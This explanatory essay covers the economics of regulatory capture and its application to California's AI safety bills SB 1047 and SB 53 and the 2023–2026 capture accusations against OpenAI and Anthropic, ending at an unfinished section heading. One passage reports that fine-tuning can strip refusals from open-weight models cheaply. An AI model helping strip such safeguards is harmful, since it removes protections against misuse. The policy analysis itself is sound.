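# When Safety Regulation Is Seen as Protecting Incumbents, and How That View Spreads

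## How a safety rule can protect established firms, and how to tell when it does

Governments use safety regulation to try to reduce the harm that products, technologies and workplaces can do. A rule may require tests before a product goes on sale, a licence before a company can operate, or regular reports to an inspector. Complying costs money, and an incumbent, meaning a firm or state that already holds a strong position in the field a rule covers, usually has the staff and cash to do it, while a newcomer may not. So people who dislike a safety rule often object that it protects incumbents from competition, and some add that this was its purpose. Governments, companies and campaigners have had this argument over nuclear exports, genetically modified crops, radio licences, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

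Whether a safety rule protects incumbents is often confused with whether people believe it does. A rule that doesn't protect incumbents can still be widely distrusted, and one that does can shut out competitors for decades with few complaints. Economists have mostly studied whether the protection is real.

### Why an industry might want regulation

Their usual name for the problem is regulatory capture: regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The classic statement comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), who argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

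Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can ask the state to use that power to give it money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. The drawback of money is that newcomers will enter the industry to claim a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners preferred the more wasteful quota because they would have had to split the cash with every new refinery.

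Stigler's closest example to a safety rule is the limit on truck weights. Heavy trucks do damage roads, and by the early 1930s every American state limited their weight. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, and only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves. Stigler also compared the states statistically and found looser limits where farms owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were better. He interpreted these results as evidence of the influence of farmers and railways.

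The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Carrigan and Coglianese report the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's objection that thinly populated states have longer railway hauls but also fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. A legislature that cared only about safety could have produced much the same pattern. The Texas and Louisiana limits are harder to explain by safety alone.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

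Stigler's theory doesn't explain why safety rules usually have sincere supporters who make nothing from them. The economist Bruce Yandle explained how such people fit in with *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 Yandle had joined a US government office that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, many already knew it, and some of the regulated firms feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

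Bruce Yandle's example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators like it too because it is easy to administer. "Bootleggers and Baptists" now refers to any coalition in which one group backs a rule on moral grounds and another profits from it. The two groups don't have to coordinate, and the first may not know the second exists.

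Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that the two groups want the same law but not the same details. Bootleggers favour a ban on Sunday sales but would be ruined by a ban on Sunday drinking. The details of a rule can therefore help show whether it protects established firms. Signs include stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, "grandfather" clauses that exempt existing firms, and a requirement to use a particular technology where the rule could have set a target. Yandle's main example is the 1977 US Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that cleans the exhaust, whether it burned clean or dirty coal. Environmental groups mostly welcomed the rule, as did producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern states, whose western competitors lost the advantage of selling a cleaner fuel.

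### When a costly rule pays

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this tactic raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until smaller ones fail and may or may not recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals survive, because firms with higher costs produce less, which lets the large firm raise its price or its market share. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the large firm.

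Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The tactic pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's own average cost. If the dominant firm keeps its output steady, the price rise is approximately

Δp = Δc / (1 + e / (s × (1 − m)))

where Δc is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, e measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, s measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and m is the dominant firm's share of the market. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the small firms' unit cost and $1 to the dominant firm's, with m at one half, e at 1 and s at 2. The price goes up by $5, and the dominant firm clears an extra $4 on every unit. Its customers pay for this. If they would desert at the slightest increase (a very large e), the price cannot rise and the scheme fails.

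Many safety rules impose a fixed cost. A test report costs the same whether ten people or ten million buy the product. Such a cost has little effect on a small firm's day-to-day prices, but it can prevent the firm from starting or force it to close.

Suppose a safety rule costs every firm $2 million a year. One firm has revenue of $20 million and another has $20 billion, and both keep eight cents of each dollar as profit. The rule turns the small firm's $1.6 million profit into a $400,000 loss, while the large firm loses about eleven hours of its $1.6 billion annual profit. The large firm comes out ahead if two firms of the smaller size close and their customers switch to it, because the $40 million in new sales brings in $3.2 million in profit. It also gains when the cost deters newcomers from starting, though nobody can count them.

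Now exempt every firm with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption puts the small firm back where it started. The large firm still pays its $2 million but no longer gains anything from it, so it has lost its selfish reason to support the rule. Among the firms still covered, the burden is heaviest just above the threshold, where a firm with $600 million in revenue pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the large firm does. A firm with $499 million would need about $25 million in extra sales to cover the cost of crossing the threshold, so it may prefer not to grow. And if small firms can cause the harm as easily as large ones, exempting them makes the rule less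 protective.

In practice, the smallest firms don't always bear the heaviest burden. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM 2023), a US trade body with an interest in the answer, put the burden of federal regulation at $50,100 per employee for small manufacturers and $24,800 for large ones, which fits the first half of the example. But *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, which estimates the share of wage bills that firms across the economy spent on compliance work between 2002 and 2014, found a different pattern. Firms with about 500 employees spent a share roughly 40 percent higher than small or large firms did. One possible reason costs climb with size is that small firms face lighter rules. The Cato Institute, summarising the same research, notes that such costs reward firms for staying small.

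A safety rule can protect established firms without anyone planning it. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that rules can improve health or safety and still favour established firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples: the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective, which large companies bear more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the business. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes supervising AI developers somewhat as governments supervise banks, also acknowledges that heavy compliance costs can unintentionally entrench the large AI laboratories.

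### Capture runs both ways

If a rule can protect incumbents by accident, the fact that they benefit does not by itself prove capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore use a stricter definition, in which an industry captures regulation when it intentionally and actively pulls it, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own. To show this, a critic must say what the public interest would have required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move.

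Few accusations meet that standard. Carpenter and Moss discuss the American workplace health rule that limits cotton dust in textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi had noticed that the large mills stopped asking for changes once they complied, and he presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but Carpenter and Moss answer that the rule could have survived for other reasons, such as inertia, public support, or the difficulty of changing any policy in Washington.

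They also distinguish weak capture from strong. If a rule would prevent $100 million of harm and cost $40 million, but lobbying makes it $30 million worse, the public is still $30 million better off than with no rule. This is weak capture, and a reason to repair the rule. If the lobbying did $70 million of damage instead, the public would be better off without the rule. This is strong capture, which Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, suspect is rare.

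Industry can also capture a regulator to get *less* regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule weakened, left unenforced or scrapped against the public interest. They judge that it is probably now much more common than the older kind, in which firms seek rules as a barrier to competitors. Concern about corporate influence on safety rules should therefore extend to missing and weak rules.

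Large companies can get a statute weakened and still have it weigh more heavily on their smaller competitors. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts how California hurriedly passed its consumer privacy act in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. Industry lobbyists softened the text, so large companies got a weaker law than they had feared, but the state's own assessment still expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson grants that the act expanded users' rights and that nobody need have acted in bad faith, so on the Carpenter and Moss scale it looks like weak capture at most.

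The capture story supports Dickinson's larger thesis that legislatures should mostly refrain from passing new laws for new technologies. Carpenter and Moss observe that people who casually allege capture tend to demand that the rule be abolished and seldom propose a way to fix it. A firm that would have to pay to comply with a safety rule has an incentive to say it protects incumbents, and an incumbent that stands to gain from the rule has an incentive to talk about safety. Either claim may still be true, but the accuser's interests deserve as much scrutiny as the accused's. For the same reason, the 249 instances of capture patterns that AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found in 100 articles on AI policy are accusations, not yet proven cases.

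### Five questions to ask of a rule

1. Who asked for the rule, and who opposed it? Lobbying by incumbents is evidence of motive and action. It is not conclusive, since a firm may back a rule because it fears a harsher one, or because it really is worried about the danger. What it asked for in the details usually tells more than its support for the principle.
2. On whom does the cost fall? This depends on whether the cost is fixed or grows with size, who is exempt, and whether existing products escape. An outsider can often work it out with a pencil, without guessing at anyone's intentions.
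3. Does the rule reduce the harm it names? If it does, the incumbent's gain may be a by-product. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for assuming that private and public interests conflict, when a rule can serve both.
4. Could a less exclusive rule do the same? Stigler put this to the oil quota: if national defence had been the aim, a tariff would have been the cheaper tool, because the Treasury would have kept the proceeds. Yandle's equivalent is a pollution limit that a plant may meet by any method. The alternative has to work as well as the original, though. A rule that excludes fewer people because it demands less safety is no answer.
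5. Who made the charge of protection, and what did they stand to gain?

The same questions apply between countries. States that already have a technology are like the established firms, and other states are the newcomers. No common legislature or court can force the newcomers to accept the resulting rules.

### What outsiders do when they think a rule is unfair

Carpenter and Moss note that the widespread belief in regulatory capture weakens trust in government, whether or not a given agency has been captured. Perceived exclusivity, the belief among people outside a regime that its rules exist to keep them out, can do more direct damage, because a safety rule often needs those people's cooperation.

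The few countries able to make a dangerous machine might agree to sell it only to buyers who accept inspections. A country that thinks this arrangement is a cartel might refuse to join, go without the machine, and say why. Inspectors would have no access there, but everyone would know which country was outside the agreement, and negotiators could bargain over its return.

A member might instead comply only on paper by signing, filing the reports, and steering the inspectors away from the building that matters. This is worse for safety than it appears, because the other members relax. Only an inspection or a leak will reveal the evasion, not membership figures.

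The third possibility is that a country gets around the rule by designing its own machine or buying from a supplier outside the agreement. This is slow and expensive, so it may need a strong grievance to begin. Once it succeeds, the original sellers lose their leverage, and offering fairer terms later may not restore it.

A country can do more than one of these, for instance by signing to buy time while its engineers work. It can also do any of them without feeling unfairly treated, because compliance is expensive or because it wants the dangerous thing for its own sake. Evasion is therefore poor evidence of a grievance unless there is other evidence, such as complaints that predate it or a change in conduct once the terms improved.

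## California's two AI safety bills, 2024 and 2025

California's legislature passed safety bills for the most powerful AI models in 2024 and 2025, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both concerned catastrophes, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with an AI model's help, and both spared small companies most of the burden. Opponents still criticized SB 1047 as benefiting the largest AI firms, although most of those firms also opposed it.

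### What SB 1047 required

The amount of computation used to train an AI model is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) therefore used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, had duties of its own only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would reset the operation counts every year, but it couldn't change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

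Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a protocol explaining how it would test for danger. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. From 2026 it also had to get an outside audit every year, and it had to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

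If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties were about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, on top of any damages.

Earlier drafts were stricter. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, by 32 votes to 1, had no $100 million threshold and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. In July, Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that the performance clause would have reached ever smaller companies as the technology improved. Wiener dropped that clause and added the $100 million threshold.

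A larger set of changes followed on August 15. They are listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who worked for a co-sponsor of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Wiener removed the threat of perjury charges, dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and set the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent disaster, the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". Another change, requested by the AI company Anthropic, prevented the state from seeking penalties for careless safety practices until harm had happened or was about to. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called this the most significant amendment and said it made the bill much less protective.

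### The charge and the people who made it

In late 2023, before the bill was introduced, President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure of 10^26 operations, and Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* answered critics who thought such rules would benefit only the biggest companies. One of the critics it quoted was a board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

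That firm led the public campaign against SB 1047. Its partner Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". Midha argued that big technology companies have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape vague definitions in their favour, while startups, academics and open-source researchers do not. In a letter to Wiener that August, a16z (2024) added that startups would need expensive outside counsel to certify their models' safety, which would benefit big tech. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the bill "might protect the Big Tech". *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned instead that the Frontier Model Division's five-person board would be an easy target for lobbyists. Wiener's amendments removed the division and kept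 a nine-member board, with a seat for the open-source community and a ban on members holding a financial interest in the firms they regulated.

Most of these critics had money or a mission at stake. a16z said it held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a partisan account from the supporters' side, points out that Li had founded a startup with a16z's backing. Supporters also had ties to AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the group that Calvin worked for, was a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, which backed the bill. Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in another AI company after critics called the stake a conflict of interest.

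### Two claims that don't survive the text

More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by the startup incubator Y Combinator, warning that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024) traced the claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Brookings explained that an honest mistake isn't perjury, because a conviction requires a statement that the speaker knew to be false. Lawyers for a16z made the objection more carefully. They accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but said that executives would have to swear to guesses about unknown risks and might fear that a prosecutor would judge those guesses differently. The objection no longer applied after August 15, and the bill that reached Newsom contained no criminal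 penalty.

The other claim was that the bill would make small startups liable. Midha asked whether the $100 million threshold included salaries, data and earlier training runs. In the final text, it included only the computing power used to train the model. a16z noted in its letter that many startups had raised well over $100 million, but the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, and few young companies spend that much on a single run. The firm also said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But duties fell only on a "developer", which the final text defined as someone who had trained a covered model or done fine-tuning above the $10 million floor.

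A smaller part of the objection is correct. SB 1047 took no account of revenue, so a startup that did spend $100 million of investors' money training one model would have had the same duties as Google.

Li warned that the "kill switch" requirement would destroy open-source AI, because a developer can't shut down a model that others have downloaded. The complaint was fairer than it looked, since Brookings found that the wording was ambiguous when Li wrote, and the last amendments limited the duty to models under the developer's control.

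### The opponents' best argument

The best argument against SB 1047 concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Few startups can afford to train a large model, so many build on free ones, such as Meta's Llama. Meta can train Llama to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but it can't stop someone who downloads the model from fine-tuning the refusals away. Brookings reported that people could do this to the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill required developers to test for the risks of such modifications and take reasonable care against them. Understanding AI argued that, with an unclear standard and millions of dollars at risk, any good corporate lawyer would tell Meta not to release models above the bill's threshold.

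Others agreed. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), in a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, predicted that developers would respond by ending releases of open models, which smaller companies depended on. Government Technology quoted Meta's complaint about "disproportionate obligations on model developers". Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-model organisations Hugging Face and EleutherAI, compared the bill to making the developer of a word processor vouch that nobody would use it to type a ransom note.

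If Meta had stopped releasing open models, startups would have had to buy access from closed-model companies such as OpenAI and Google or use weaker free models. SB 1047 could therefore have strengthened some established firms without imposing any duties on startups, and exempting small firms would not have prevented this.

The bill did limit developers' liability by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute. Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weight model when Meta released it in July 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold, so only its successors could be covered. Brookings noted that existing negligence law might already expose Meta to much the same liability, but conceded that a jury could find it careless to release a dangerous model without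 restriction. Some supporters thought the bill should have this effect, because they believed a model that can't pass such a test shouldn't be available for download.

LAist also reported that Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill became law. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese.

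### Who took which side

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which counts against the view that the bill was designed to protect the leading AI companies. The reason OpenAI (2024) gave Wiener was that frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, raised national security questions that belonged to the federal government. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill.

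Of the large developers, only xAI backed the bill outright. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

Three of the biggest AI companies opposed the bill, which is good evidence against a deliberate scheme by those firms. Their opposition is also what the economics of raising rivals' costs would predict for a bill that spared small competitors. But it is much weaker evidence about the bill's effects, so Astral Codex Ten went too far in saying that it proved the capture charge "exactly wrong". A company can oppose a rule that would help it against some competitors because it expects to do even better with no rule, or with a weaker one from Congress. And Meta, which gives its best models away, wasn't protecting the same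 business as OpenAI.

Anthropic's motives are the hardest to classify. It already had a safety protocol of the kind the bill required, and complained in its letter that some developers didn't. A law that made those developers spend what Anthropic was already spending would have helped it a little. But the bill covered only very expensive models, so the only competitors it could burden this way were large or very well funded. Anthropic's amendments also made enforcement lighter, which is odd if it wanted to burden rivals. If Anthropic did distort the bill in its own interest, this was closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which industry weakens a rule.

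The charge persuaded some politicians and investors more than it did the public. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together. The poll measured support for the bill, so it is only indirect evidence of how the public viewed the charge. The opponents' claims had more influence in Washington. Members of Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, relied on Li's article about the kill switch when they came out against the bill, and OpenAI quoted Lofgren and cited Pelosi in its own letter. By then officeholders had lent their authority to the claims, which they had taken partly from an interested party.

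The August amendments are a fairly clean test of whether concessions change minds, since little else changed that month. They did shift the position of Anthropic, which had already offered conditional support. In a second letter, on August 19, the House Science Committee Democrats credited the improvements but still found substantial problems. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who was not neutral, couldn't think of any opponent who had dropped the charge that the bill was a big-company plot. The people who made that charge most loudly had objected to regulating models at all, and Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", which no change to the thresholds could have provided.

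### Why Newsom vetoed it

The legislature passed the final bill, by 29 votes to 9 in the Senate, but Newsom vetoed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models" and might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also thought it should have considered whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. These were not the reasons opponents had campaigned on, and he did not mention capture or startups. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

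Wiener had added the $100 million threshold to reassure small companies that the bill wasn't aimed at them, but the governor then objected that it left small models out.

The bill's opponents may have influenced some of Newsom's other reasons for the veto. BNN Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024) reports that Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, wrote to Newsom on September 26 urging a veto. It also reports that the veto message contained many of the concerns raised at an event held by Lowe, Y Combinator's lobbyist, including the bill's inflexibility. Lowe liked to think that Y Combinator had a big impact, but lobbyists have an incentive to believe this, and the timing alone doesn't establish it.

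### SB 53: publish and report

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models and made Li one of its three leaders, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The group published its final report in June 2025, and the California Legislature cited its recommendations in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Li had been one of the best-known critics of the first bill, and her work with the group helped prepare for the second.

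SB 53 keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, drops the $100 million training-cost threshold, and adds a revenue threshold. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or silence employees who report a serious danger.

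The heavier duties apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

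| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
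| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Final Senate vote | 29 to 9 | 29 to 8 |

SB 53 addresses both of the objections to SB 1047 that had some force. A startup that raises a fortune and trains a huge model but has little revenue now has only the light duties, and the law's civil penalty doesn't apply to it. A company that releases open weights has to publish its risk assessments but isn't liable under SB 53 for what others do with the model. But a developer could publish a candid assessment of a dangerous model, follow a lax framework to the letter, and release the model without breaking this law. For a firm at the $500 million revenue threshold, the largest penalty for a violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

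Both bills also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups access to hardware they can't afford. It came from a third co-sponsor, the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action. Opponents Lofgren and Mozilla both singled it out for praise. CalCompute is the only provision in either bill that would make it easier to compete with the big firms, but neither bill funded it. SB 53 creates a group of 14 unpaid members to plan the cluster, but their work has to wait until the legislature appropriates money.

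### What explains the different outcome

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final vote as 29 to 8, with one fewer vote against than in 2024. Legislators had hardly changed their minds, but the governor had. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 can't fully explain his change, because SB 53 places its duties on even fewer companies and still uses the number of computing operations in training as its first test for which models it covers. Legislators acknowledged in the bill's text that smaller companies' models might one day become dangerous and might then require another law.

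SB 53's milder content probably mattered more, along with the working group, which let Newsom sign something his own experts had prepared. The effects of the revenue threshold and the move from liability to disclosure are hard to isolate because Wiener changed both at once and also dropped the audits and the ban on risky releases. By then, several large developers had also adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly required them to keep doing what they had promised. Companies fight less over a law that costs them less, whether or not it looks fairer to newcomers, and two bills are not enough to tell whether lower costs or apparent fairness reduced the opposition.

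The charge that safety regulation protects incumbents persisted despite the new design. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and within weeks of the bill's signing a White House official accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

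Outsiders can only partly check whether companies have complied with SB 53 during 2026. The frameworks and model reports are public, so a missing one is easy to notice. But the incident reports and the assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 2027.

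## The charge against OpenAI and Anthropic, and how it spread

When David Sacks, a White House official, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, the argument was already more than two years old. Venture capitalists and open-source developers had first made it against OpenAI.

### Altman asks for a licence

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. ChatGPT was less than six months old and OpenAI was ahead of everyone, so Altman seemed to be asking the government to vet OpenAI's future competitors. He also said that new rules shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source projects.

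That June Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI in an essay. He cast people sincerely worried about AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. (The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.) In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, raised the same worry.

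All three had a business reason to dislike licensing. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, Meta was giving its models away, and Hugging Face hosts models that others have released. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate accusers, including these three.

OpenAI's later conduct fits the charge poorly. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and AIAL reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined a16z and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in forming a political fund to promote "industry-friendly policies", with tens of millions of dollars pledged. OpenAI may still have wanted a federal licence in 2023, since a company can support one rule and oppose another. But by 2025 the accusers were mostly targeting Anthropic, which was still asking for rules.

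### The White House takes up the charge

Vice President JD Vance brought the idea into government in February 2025, when he suggested at a summit in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, recounts the remark.

On October 14, 2025, Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" in a post replying to Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. He held Anthropic principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

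The people who joined the dispute were hardly neutral. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using California to legislate for the whole country. Anthropic's most prominent defender was the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long statement on October 21 that rejected "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions and quoted Vance with approval.

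Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, had less at stake. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), he judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears, and called the accusation convenient for the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors.

Sacks's argument about startups was weak, because SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from the heavier duties. His argument about state laws was stronger. Anthropic had repeatedly opposed a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, and a small company that sells across the country may find fifty sets of rules much harder to follow than one. That is a real burden on small firms, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted them to bear it.

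### The fight over Chinese open-weight models

The dispute grew in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic asked for more than disclosure. In June, Amodei published a policy essay and told ABC News that the government should be able, "in a narrow way", to block the deployment of unsafe technology (Good Morning America, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026).

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* gave critics a good analogy, in which the companies that invent drugs design the approval process for generic copies and make it so expensive that no generic ever reaches a pharmacy. Open-weight models are the AI industry's closest equivalent to generics. They are cheap, and they take customers from the companies that sell access to closed models.

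Then a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a lower cost. American companies already had reason to switch. Fortune (2026) reported that the delivery company DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they were much cheaper.

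Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It noted that closed-model companies stood to benefit if the government scrutinized open ones more closely. Sacks and other critics said this could amount to regulatory capture.

The other side organised within two days. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rallied companies behind a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more people do. Microsoft and Meta signed. Quartz (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI held back at first but added their names over the weekend. OpenAI had therefore warned about open-weight models and signed a letter defending them within a week, which left Anthropic as the prominent holdout.

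Amodei answered on July 27 that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wanted mandatory safety testing, tighter controls on chips, and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). According to Quartz, he also conceded that a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition", but said this had never been his goal.

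That concession settles the economics of a ban, but Amodei's proposals are harder to judge. Controls on chips and distillation are meant to slow Chinese developers, who are also Anthropic's cheapest competitors. The effect of mandatory testing would depend on the test. If a model had to stay safe after a user removed its safeguards, probably no powerful open-weight model could pass, and the test would amount to a ban. If a model only had to avoid making attacks easier than existing models already did, many could pass. People on both sides spent July arguing about whether Amodei wanted a ban, but the design of the test mattered more.

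On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed regulatory capture among the first criticisms, along with naivety about China. The charge was weak here because the signatories worked for companies that compete fiercely with each other, and Meta had just signed the letter defending open weights. On the same day, Zuckerberg presented broad access to AI as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

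### A "DMV for AI"

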